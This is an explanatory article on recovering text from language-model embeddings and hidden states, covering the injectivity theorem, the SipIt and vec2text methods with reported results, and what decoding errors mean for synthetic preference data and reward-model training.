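# Decoding language-model embeddings back into text, and what decoding errors do to preference data

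## Tokens, embeddings and reward models

A language model can turn a whole sentence or document into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector). Decoding an embedding means producing text from it. Search systems compare embeddings to find related documents, and many companies keep them in databases. Privacy researchers want to know whether someone who steals such a database can decode the embeddings and read the original documents. Researchers who train models want to alter embeddings and decode the results into new training text. Some of that text could be preference pairs, the better and worse answers from which a reward model learns to score responses.

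### From a sentence to one vector

A tokenizer cuts a string into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The procedure starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. To encode a new string, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them, so the same string always gives the same "canonical" token sequence. For example, the sentence "the cat slept" might become "the", "_cat" and "_slept", with the underscore standing for a space.

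The vocabulary allows other splits too. "_cat" could be "_" and "cat", or "_", "c" and "at", and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. These splits print identically but are different inputs to the model. When Zheng and colleagues fed models randomly chosen non-canonical splits, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual benchmark performance and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Because "the same text" can mean the same string or the same token sequence, researchers who claim to have recovered a text should specify which they mean.

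The model next looks up a starting vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one hidden state per position. In a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a common size at seven or eight billion parameters, our three tokens give a grid of 3 rows and 4,096 columns in each layer. Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which the hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*). The row for "the" stays the same whatever comes next, and only the row for "_slept" depends on the whole sentence.

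To get one vector for the text, something has to reduce three rows to one. This step is pooling, and a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, gives it a general form:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the hidden state at position i, usually in the last layer, and αᵢ is its weight. Last-token pooling sets αₙ to 1 and every other weight to 0. It is the most common choice for decoder-only models, because only the last position has the full context. Mean pooling gives every position the weight 1/n.

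Embedding models also use pooling, and developers train them so that related texts get nearby vectors. Many pipelines then normalise the output, which means dividing the vector by its own length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Normalising discards the original length, so (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8). Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used normalised outputs from three embedding models: GTR-base (768 numbers), Mistral's mistral-embed (1,024) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (1,536). A result about last-token hidden states may not hold for the pooled and normalised output of an embedding model.

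### A map from three texts to a plane

Shrink the model to a map that takes three texts to points in a plane.

| Text | Point |
|---|---|
| the cat slept | (1, 2) |
| the dog slept | (2, 2) |
| rain fell | (5, 0) |

This map is injective, meaning that no two texts share a point. It therefore has an inverse on those three points, which maps (2, 2) back to "the dog slept". If the map instead sent "the dog slept" to (1, 2), where there is already another text, no method could determine from (1, 2) alone which of the two was the input.

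The toy map reaches only three points of the plane. It is not surjective because some points, such as (1.5, 2), have no text in the table that maps to them.

A map can be injective or surjective without being both. *LangMAP* (2026), a paper on tokenization, describes the map from token sequences to strings as "generally non-injective", because several token sequences can produce the same string. But this map is surjective if the vocabulary contains every byte as a token, since each string then has at least one token sequence. By contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the map from token sequences to last-token hidden states is injective with probability one for standard decoder-only transformers.

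Injectivity guarantees that a vector has at most one source but gives no method for finding it. In the toy case, one can look up the source in the table, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^150 sequences of 32 tokens, far too many to list.

### Two meanings of "decoding an embedding"

Inversion means recovering a text from its embedding, such as the point (2, 2). In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) write the encoder as a function φ from a token sequence x to a vector e = φ(x), and search for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e. Inversion has a right answer, and an experimenter who kept the original text can compare the result with it. An attacker without the original can embed a guess and check whether the result equals e. That check fails if a different text has the same embedding as the original,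 but Morris and colleagues explicitly assume that such collisions are rare enough to ignore.

No text produced the point (1.5, 2), which is midway between the embeddings of "the cat slept" and "the dog slept", so a text decoder has no original to recover. It will still write something, perhaps "the pet slept", which we can judge only by how well it fits that point. The two original sentences are equally close to the midpoint, but if the decoder writes either one, it undoes the alteration and returns an existing example.

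*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) presents a language model that describes hypothetical films, given only a point in a space of film embeddings. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues at IBM used text decoded from points in an embedding space to help train models. They chose two maths problems from a sparse region of a model's embedding space, averaged their token vectors, and fed the average to the model after a prompt telling it to copy its input. A larger "teacher" model received the two original problems and the decoded text, and wrote a new problem with an answer.

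With 500 problems made this way, Granite 3 8B Code Instruct scored 78.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, compared with 76.1% with 500 problems made from randomly chosen originals. The difference is hard to attribute to the decoding, because the researchers also chose the originals differently in the two conditions. Their decoder also received one vector for each token position, which is easier to decode than a single embedding.

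### Five measures of a decoded text

Let the original be "the cat slept" and the decoder's output "the dog slept".

- *Exact match* is the percentage of outputs identical to the original, and this output would not count.
- *Token F1* measures how far the tokens of the two texts overlap, whatever their order; two tokens of three agree here, which gives 0.67.
- *BLEU* measures shared runs of tokens, usually up to four in a row, on a scale from 0 to 100, so scrambled order lowers it.
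- *Cosine similarity* compares embeddings instead of words: it is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and equals 1 when they point the same way.
- *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a language model gives a text; if every token gets probability 1/4, perplexity is 4, and lower values mean more predictable text.

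The definitions of the word-match measures and cosine similarity follow Morris and colleagues. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of their work, uses the same definitions. There are small differences elsewhere; for example, Elaasar and Lopes ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces when they count exact matches.

A decoded text can be wrong even when its embedding has a high cosine similarity to the original's. In the toy map, for example, the cat and the dog have a cosine similarity of 0.95. When Morris and colleagues ran their decoder without its correction steps on real 32-token passages, cosine similarity averaged 0.91 and token F1 was 67 out of 100, but the decoder recovered none of the passages exactly.

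Perplexity also needs care, because it depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The probability that a decoder gives to the *true* text is relevant to recovery. In *Rep2Text* (2025), a study of decoding text from a single token's hidden state, perplexity fell and token-level scores rose as the training set grew. If a separate language model scores the decoder's *output*, perplexity measures only how natural the writing is, so "The dog slept" would do well whatever the true text was.

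### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt x: a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. If the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a shirt, y⁺ might explain how to use salt and cold water, and y⁻ might recommend buying another shirt. A person or a second model chooses the preferred response. Developers train a reward model r on many such pairs to score any response. They then use the scores to guide the training of a language model or to pick the best of several candidate answers.

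The usual training objective goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, state it as an average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside σ is the reward margin, and σ converts it into the probability that y⁺ wins the comparison. If the stain advice scores 2.0 and the shopping advice 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −1.5, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the margin, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give 0.20.

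The same formula determines the size of the correction. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives −(1 − σ(margin)), so a pair pushes the margin upwards with a strength of 0.18 when the model ranks it correctly at a margin of 1.5, and 0.82 when the margin is −1.5. Training therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Some of those labels will be wrong, and the loss can't distinguish them from correct ones.

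### Why anyone would decode vectors into preference data

Collecting human labels takes money and time. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that commissioning human-labelled data again would cost about $1.30 per example, based on crowdworker costs that another group published in 2022. Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cost less, at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to annotate, and the whole effort ran for roughly nine months.

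Altering an embedding takes very little work by comparison, because no model has to write a new response and nobody has to judge one. One shifts the vector of a labeled response slightly and gives the new vector the same label, assuming that the small shift leaves the preference unchanged. Tao and colleagues make new pairs this way and train a reward model on the vectors, without decoding them.

Text is still more useful than vectors for several purposes. Many reward models take text as input. So does direct preference optimization, the method Banerjee and colleagues use, because it needs the probability of each response word by word. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A person can also read a decoded pair and discard it if it makes no sense. Vectors are specific to the model that computed them, so a network built for the 1,536-number vectors of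 text-embedding-3-small cannot use the 768-number vectors of GTR-base.

Comparing decoding with the price of human labels overstates the case for it, however. A language model can already write two responses and have another model judge them, which Banerjee and colleagues estimate costs one to two cents a pair, and a text decoder also costs money to run. Variety may be the stronger argument for decoding. In their experiments, most of the benefit from synthetic pairs came from the first few hundred dollars spent and then levelled off, plausibly because one generator and one judge supplied less and less that was new. Decoding points between the embeddings of existing responses might produce examples that the generator would not have written, but the closest test of that idea, by Jayaraman and colleagues, used maths problems and no preference pairs.

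## Distinct texts, distinct hidden states, and exact recovery

In October 2025, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never end in the same last-token hidden state. This holds even though the state has a fixed size (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, whatever the prompt's length) and some components of a transformer discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of each vector before rescaling it, so it gives (1, 3) and (2, 4) the same output. But two texts are merged this way only if they produce exactly such a pair of vectors, which is extremely unlikely in a continuous space.

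### The theorem

Write θ for all the parameters of a decoder-only transformer and r(s; θ) for the last-token state of a prompt s in the final layer. The developer draws the starting parameters at random, for example from a Gaussian distribution, and then runs any finite number of gradient-descent steps. With probability one over the random start, the trained parameters satisfy

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) whenever s ≠ s′

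for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

"With probability one" allows exceptions. For example, if "cat" and "dog" are given exactly the same starting vector, "the cat slept" and "the dog slept" produce the same hidden state. But such settings fill no volume in the space of all settings, so a random draw has probability zero of selecting one.

A prompt here means a token sequence. Two different ways of splitting the string "the cat slept" into tokens therefore give different hidden states, and anyone who recovers the token sequence also has the string.

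Denis Sutter and others had earlier proved a result about the whole grid of hidden states, one row per position, in a network with random, untrained weights. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this result is weaker. Two prompts that first differ at the second token already differ in the second row of the grid, so a difference between the grids doesn't show that the last rows differ.

### Why almost every network separates its inputs

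Fix two prompts, s and s′, and consider the squared distance between their states as the parameters vary:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, a and b, and maps "the cat slept" to a² and "the dog slept" to b. Then h = (a² − b)², and the prompts collide when b = a². The points where this happens form a parabola in the (a, b) plane. A parabola has no area, so a random point in the plane lies on it with probability zero.

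The proof needs only the volume of the collision set, so it doesn't matter that nobody can write the set down for a network with billions of parameters. The volume follows from a property called real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property. Sums, products and compositions preserve it, as do quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer combines matrix products, exponentials in the attention weights, division by positive sums, and a smooth activation function such as GELU, all of which are real-analytic. Layer normalisation is too, because a small positive constant keeps its denominator away from zero. So h is real-analytic in θ.

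A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume ("measure zero"). The older activation function ReLU, which outputs max(0, x), isn't real-analytic, because it is zero on half of the number line and positive on the other half.

One parameter setting that separates s from s′ is enough to rule out "zero everywhere". Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand, in two cases.

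- *The prompts have different lengths or different last tokens.* Set all weights in the transformer layers to zero. Each layer then passes its input through unchanged, and the last state is just the starting vector of the last token plus a vector for its position. Choose different starting vectors and the states differ.
- *The prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier,* like "the cat slept" and "the dog slept". Set one attention head so that the last position takes nearly all its input from the first position where the prompts differ. Give "cat" and "dog" different vectors there, and the difference reaches the last state.

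These settings would make useless language models, but the argument uses them only to show that h is not zero everywhere. The collision set for this pair therefore has zero volume. A finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets also has zero volume.

That proves the result for an untrained network. Training could in principle invalidate it, because a gradient step might map a whole region of parameter space into the collision set. For example, on the loss θ²/2, a step of size 1 sends every starting point to exactly 0.

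A gradient step with step size η moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss. It changes nearby volumes by a factor equal to the determinant of I − η∇²L(θ), with ∇²L the matrix of second derivatives. A step can only squash volume flat where this determinant is zero. The determinant is itself real-analytic, so again one setting with a non-zero value suffices. With all parameters at zero it equals

(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

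where d is the size of a hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the correct next-token distribution. With three words, one of them correct, w is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and ‖w‖² is 0.67. A step size of 0.1 then gives 0.993^d, which is positive. The same holds for any step size between 0 and 1, because ‖w‖ is always below 1.

Outside a set of zero volume, then, each step only stretches and bends parameter space locally, so the settings that a step would send into the collision set also have zero volume. The random start avoids them, and the same argument applies to every later step.

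Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the result from hidden states to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. They use this to argue that, in theory, a large enough set of a model's answers identifies the system prompt used to generate them.

### Where the conditions bite

Models used in practice already meet some of the conditions, such as having at least four numbers in each hidden state and at least one attention head in each layer. But the restriction to decoder-only models excludes some systems, including GTR-base, the encoder-based embedding model from the earlier inversion work.

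The proof also assumes that each position has its own learned vector, as in GPT-2. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate some of the vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. In such a model, the prompts "no" and "no no", with nothing in front of them, have the same last-token state at every layer, whatever the model's weights. Attention outputs a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for each position so far, and the rotation doesn't change these. Every position starts from the same token vector, so the value vectors are all equal, and any average of them is that same vector. The two last-token states therefore match after the first layer and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

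A start-of-text marker, which Llama's tokenizer adds by default, prevents this collision because the average then includes a different vector. The collision also requires a prompt that repeats a single token, so it will rarely matter. But it means the theorem does not apply to rotary models without some extra assumption.

A later version of the theorem allows for such cases. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, proves that, for each layer, either some pair of different prompts has the same hidden state under every parameter setting, or almost every setting gives all prompts different hidden states. The second case still holds after training with any smooth optimiser whose steps don't shrink any region of parameter space to zero volume. Under the usual idealisation, this includes Adam, the standard optimiser for language models.

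von Strauss also lists common practices that fall outside the proof: clipping weights or gradients, forcing parameters back into an allowed set, and training in low precision. Developers of large models routinely clip gradients and do much of their arithmetic in 16 bits, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their training runs.

The theorem rules out two states being equal, but it gives no minimum distance between them, even when all its conditions hold. They could differ only in the thirtieth decimal place, and that difference would be lost in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. Finding out how far apart the states of real models are requires measurement.

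### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and a set of Python programs. For each model, they compared the last-token states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its states was below 0.000001, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.129 in the middle layer.

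Von Strauss found the same growth from layer to layer in Llama 3 and Qwen models and traced it to the hidden states getting longer. After he divided by a typical length for each layer, the smallest distances stayed roughly level, so the growth doesn't indicate better separation.

Two randomly sampled prompts usually have little in common, so a random sample contains few of the pairs most likely to collide. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran a second test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. They again report no collisions, this time among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

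That total matches Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so its total must be smaller. The match also indicates that the test compared continuations of the same prompt, which differ only in their last token. The test does not include long prompts that differ in one early word, which might be harder to separate.

In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between states rose as prompts grew over short lengths, then levelled off. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, and found that this ratio fell among the worst pairs as prompts grew longer. These results can both be true, because the ratio falls if the distances stay level while longer prompts differ in more places.

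### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. An 8-bit format has 256 possible values, and a 4-bit format has 16. How quantization affects collisions depends on whether it rounds the model's weights or its hidden states.

A network with 4-bit weights still computes its hidden states at higher precision, so the states can take closely spaced values. The theorem doesn't cover such a network, because the possible 4-bit settings form a finite grid, which has zero volume and could lie entirely in the exceptional set. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the smallest distances again, in the last layer of three models with rounded weights.

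| Model | Full precision, first report | Full precision, second report | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.274 | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9.020 | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

They found no collisions in these models or in two larger ones with 4-bit weights, which have 14 and 70 billion parameters. The two full-precision columns should agree if they describe the same prompts, but they don't. One lists 1.274 for Mistral and the other lists it for Llama, which may be a copying error. The values in both columns are far above the collision threshold, so the conclusion stands, but neither column's value for Llama is safe to quote as its margin.

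The discrepancy also affects another claim, that quantization more than doubles the smallest distance. This is true of all three models with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights it is false for Mistral, and whether it is true for Llama depends on which full-precision figure is right. A larger distance could also mean only that the quantized model produces longer vectors.

Rounding the hidden states, by contrast, can make unequal vectors equal. Rounded to whole numbers, (1.1, 2.0) and (0.9, 2.1) both become (1, 2). Von Strauss computed the states of Llama 3 and Qwen models, then rounded them to 8 bits and 4 bits. He found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. So a 4-bit model may still give every prompt its own state, but storing a full-precision model's states in 4 bits may make some of them identical.

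### More texts than storable vectors

For long prompts, collisions must exist at any fixed precision. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2^65,536 different stored states. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and choosing one of them takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. A sequence of n tokens therefore takes 16.97n bits to specify. The two quantities are equal at

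n = 65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860 tokens.

Beyond that length, there are more token sequences than storable states, so some sequences must share a state. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens, so most of the lengths it permits exceed the limit. With 4 bits per number, the limit drops to about 965 tokens.

This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes real numbers with infinitely many digits. It also doesn't mean that anyone will come across a collision, because the count includes every sequence of 3,860 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If we count only plausible text, and assume a good language model has a perplexity of 8 on it, each token takes about 3 bits and the stored state has room for roughly 21,800 tokens.

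The count assumes that a model spreads its texts evenly over all storable states. No model does, so collisions can also occur below the limit. Von Strauss observed such collisions at 4 bits. There are 2^16,384 available 4-bit vectors, far more than the prompts in any sample, so those collisions occurred because states lay close together, not because there were too few vectors.

### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

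Nikolaou and colleagues give a method called SipIt for recovering a prompt from its hidden states. It requires the states at every position of one layer, and access to the model to compute states for trial inputs.

SipIt relies on each state depending only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. If we already know the earlier tokens, only one is unknown, so we can try each item in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat" and "slept", each state is two numbers, and a secret prompt has the states (1, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 0). Running the model on each candidate gives the following.

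| Recovered so far | adding "the" | adding "cat" | adding "slept" | Observed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| the | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
| the cat | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

In the first row, only "the" reproduces the observed state, so SipIt records it. In the second row, with "the" in place, only "cat" matches. The third row gives "slept". SipIt has to recompute the candidate states for each row because they depend on the words already in place.

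For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V items, this takes at most T × V trials, which is 9 here. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, the maximum is about a million trials, compared with roughly 10^94 possible sequences of that length.

A million trials is still slow, so SipIt tries the more promising candidates first. It puts an adjustable vector, the proxy, in place of the missing token. It then calculates which direction would bring the model's output closer to the observed state, moves the proxy that way, and tries the nearest untried token in the vocabulary. If that token fails, it moves the proxy again. The worst case is unchanged, because the search still tries each token at most once.

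### How much noise SipIt tolerates

Copied states may differ slightly from the originals, perhaps because of rounding or deliberately added noise. SipIt therefore accepts a candidate if its state is within a small tolerance of the observed one. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery still succeeds if, at every position, the error is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidate states.

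In the second row of the table, the two candidates closest to each other are "the" at (2, 2) and "cat" at (1, 3), which are 1.41 apart. The margin is half of that, 0.71. An observed state of (1.3, 2.8) is 0.36 from the correct word, "cat", and still closest to it. An observed state of (1.6, 2.4) is 0.85 from "cat" but only 0.57 from "the", so a search for the nearest candidate would return "the". SipIt would then compute the third row from the wrong word, and the remaining tokens would probably be wrong too.

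The margin is different for every position and prefix, and finding it exactly requires computing the states of all candidates. The proof guarantees only that the margin is above zero.

If someone alters vectors to make new training text but stays within the margin at every position, exact recovery returns the original text word for word. If the alteration is larger, the method may find no match, because it looks only for tokens that reproduce the given states. This restriction makes SipIt good for reading stolen states but useless for writing a text that lies between two existing ones.

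### What SipIt recovered

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the candidates in random order also recovered everything but took about 3,890 seconds, roughly 140 times as long. A third method, which Yuxin Wen and others had designed to find prompts with a desired effect, recovered none. Because that method wasn't designed for exact recovery, this result is little evidence of how well it does its intended task.

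On longer prompts, of 20 to 200 tokens, the choice of layer made little difference to the running time.

SipIt was equally accurate on two larger models, tested with 4-bit weights and 50 prompts of 10 tokens. Mistral-7B took 112 seconds per prompt and Llama-3.1-8B took 549. For both models, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or about 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The number of trials grew in proportion to the vocabulary, as expected from the bound.

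The paper also presents this as a test of robustness to noise. That is true only if the states came from a 4-bit model and SipIt compared them with states from a full-precision model. If the same 4-bit model produced both, the rounding would be identical, so there would be no noise to tolerate.

### Searching with gradients and committing once

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studies a variant that also works from the states at every position. This method too optimises a proxy for the missing token, but it doesn't test any real tokens until the optimisation ends. It then checks the tokens nearest to the proxy one by one and keeps the first that reproduces the observed state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token.

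The experiments used GPT-2 Small with 10-token prompts. Accuracy depended heavily on how long the optimisation ran and how many candidates were checked.

| Optimisation steps | Candidates checked, at most | Source of prompts | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10% |
| 600 | 100 | C4 (web text) | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | C4 | about 84% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% |

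Słowikowski and Majewski credit the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% to the larger number of candidates, but the row for 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates suggests that extra optimisation caused about half of it. Also, 10,000 candidates is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which is a large step towards exhaustive search.

They also ran the published SipIt code on 100 of the same prompts. It recovered all 100 at 0.65 seconds per token, while their own method, in its most accurate setting, recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token. This is a useful independent check of SipIt, although it used the same small model.

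The slower method chose 542 wrong tokens across 450 prompts. About 149 prompts contained an error, so a failed prompt had between three and four wrong tokens on average, which is consistent with the first mistake spoiling later positions. The most frequent errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the starting vectors of common words lying close together, so that a small error in the proxy is enough to pick a neighbour. They infer that names, technical terms and passwords are easier to recover than ordinary prose. The explanation is plausible, but part of the reason common words account for so many errors is that they appear so often in prompts.

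The most useful finding is that failed recoveries are easy to detect. After choosing a token, one can run the model on it and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. For correctly recovered prompts, the accumulated error stayed around 10^−11. In failed recoveries, it jumped after the first wrong token and was about ten orders of magnitude larger by the end of the prompt. Someone with the states at every position can therefore tell whether a recovery succeeded, and where it went wrong, without seeing the original text.

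### Why the last state alone is harder

All of these recoveries used one state per token. With only the last state, SipIt can't check its first guess separately. In the three-word example, we would know (3, 0) but not (1, 0) or (1, 3), and we could test a first word only by completing the whole prompt. This would take at most 27 trials instead of 9, and for 20 tokens of GPT-2, at most 10^94 instead of a million. The theorem doesn't imply that a better guess has a closer state, so changing a guess word by word to move its state closer to the target may not lead to the prompt.

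Nikolaou and colleagues write that an efficient method for this case is "left to future work". Słowikowski and Majewski's method works if a service returns a vector for every token, but not if it returns a single embedding, although they write that it "applies directly" to services that return embeddings from GPT-type models. Researchers who recover text from a single vector have mostly trained a second model, whose output is not guaranteed to match the original text.

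The same distinction limits Nikolaou and colleagues' legal argument that companies should protect stored hidden states exactly as they protect the text. SipIt directly supports this argument for a cache that keeps the states of every token. For a database with one vector per document, the theorem shows only that the vector would identify the text under ideal conditions, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the trained models work.

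## Recovering a text from a single vector

When a single vector represents a whole text, a search can't identify the words one by one, and the number of complete texts to try grows exponentially with length. Researchers instead train decoders that predict the text from the vector, sometimes incorrectly.

A wrong proposal can have three causes. There is an example of each in the earlier toy map, where "the cat slept" is at (1, 2), "the dog slept" is at (2, 2) and "rain fell" is at (5, 0).

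- *The information is missing.* If a database keeps only the second coordinate, the cat and the dog both become 2, and no decoder can tell them apart.
- *The information is present but hard to extract.* The point (2, 2) belongs to one sentence only, but without the table one would have to embed sentence after sentence until one landed there.
- *The decoder is outside its training domain.* A decoder trained only on sentences about animals will probably write about an animal when it receives (5, 0), although that point identifies "rain fell".

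If any method recovers the text, the information was in the vector. A failure tells us much less, because another decoder might have succeeded.

### Embeddings outside the theorem

The injectivity theorem covers the last-token states of decoder-only models. But embedding models often process their states further, and each extra operation can map different texts to the same vector.

Mean pooling can give two texts the same vector because different states can have the same average. If one text has the states (1, 0) and (3, 2) and another has (2, 0) and (2, 2), their last states differ but both averages are (2, 1). Normalising merges vectors that differ only in length. Truncating an embedding, which means keeping only its first few hundred numbers to save space, merges embeddings that differ only in the dropped numbers.

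Exact coincidences of this kind should be very rare in vectors with hundreds of coordinates, and a similar proof might rule out many of them. In practice, the vectors of different texts are closer together or have fewer bits to separate them, so less rounding is needed to make them identical. None of the studies below measured this effect for truncation. Elaasar and Lopes tested text-embedding-3-small only at its full 1,536 coordinates.

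In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "invertible". The strictest requires every point of the output space to have exactly one source. A weaker one requires only that no two texts in a given collection share an embedding, and Badger expects practically every model in use to meet this requirement. The third requires that someone can find a working inverse with limited compute, which Badger sets at about 24 hours on one H100 processor. Experiments with text decoders measure invertibility in this third sense.

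### How vec2text corrects its guesses

Morris and colleagues' 2023 method, vec2text, needs a target embedding e, two trained models, and access to the encoder that produced e.

1. The first model, the inverter, converts e into 16 vectors that take the place of token vectors, and writes a first guess from them.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives a vector ê.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new text.
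4. The new text becomes the guess, and the procedure returns to step 2.

Suppose the target is (2, 2) and the inverter outputs "the cat slept". The encoder maps this guess to (1, 2), so the difference is (1, 0). If the corrector learned in training that this direction separates sentences about cats from sentences about dogs, it can replace "cat" with "dog".

The corrector trains on wrong guesses, so the inverter first runs over the whole training set and saves its output. The corrector then learns to produce the original text from each saved guess and the vectors. Both models start from T5-base, a language model with about 220 million parameters.

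The loop can follow one guess or several. To follow several, it uses a beam search over whole texts, which keeps a few candidates in each round and continues from those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

In the best-known result, from 2023, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages from their GTR-base embeddings. The passages came from Natural Questions, which also supplied the training text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, the 2025 reproduction, repeated the test on 1,000 passages.

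| Correction steps | Exact match, 2023 | Exact match, 2025 | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9 | 31.4 |
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 50.7 | 49.4 |
| 20 | 40.2% | 58.2% | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| 50 | 40.6% | 59.1% | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| 50, with beam search | 92.0% | 94.0% | 97.3 | 98.5 |

All rows start from the same kind of embedding, so for most passages the vector contained enough information to identify the text, although the inverter alone got only part of the wording right. The corrections and the search recovered the rest. Increasing the number of correction steps from 20 to 50 hardly helped, but the beam search more than doubled exact matches in the 2023 figures.

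The 2025 study ran the published model weights without training new ones, so it confirms how well those weights perform but doesn't show that a second training run would do as well. The gap of 18 percentage points in exact matches at 20 and 50 steps has no clear explanation, since the BLEU scores are almost the same.

### Longer texts and unfamiliar ones

Recovery was much worse for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on passages of about 81 tokens. With 50 steps and beam search, the exact-match rate was 8.0% in 2023 and 8.1% in the reproduction.

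Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% for 32-token passages embedded with the same model, using a decoder trained for that length. They never released that decoder, so *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* used their decoder for texts of up to 128 tokens and recovered only 4.8%. Both tests used the same embedding model and passages from the same collection. The earlier result shows that much of the information was present in the embeddings, so recovery probably dropped because the decoder was used outside its training domain.

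Length alone doesn't explain it, though, because the 128-token decoder did very well on Quora questions, which average only 16 tokens. One possible reason is that the 32-token test cut passages off, often in mid-sentence, whereas the Quora questions were complete. A decoder trained on passages of up to 128 tokens would have seen short texts mainly when they ended naturally. Nobody has tested this explanation.

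The reproduction also ran this decoder on 200 texts from each of several other collections.

| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora (questions) | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal-1M (news) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (web passages, used in training) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
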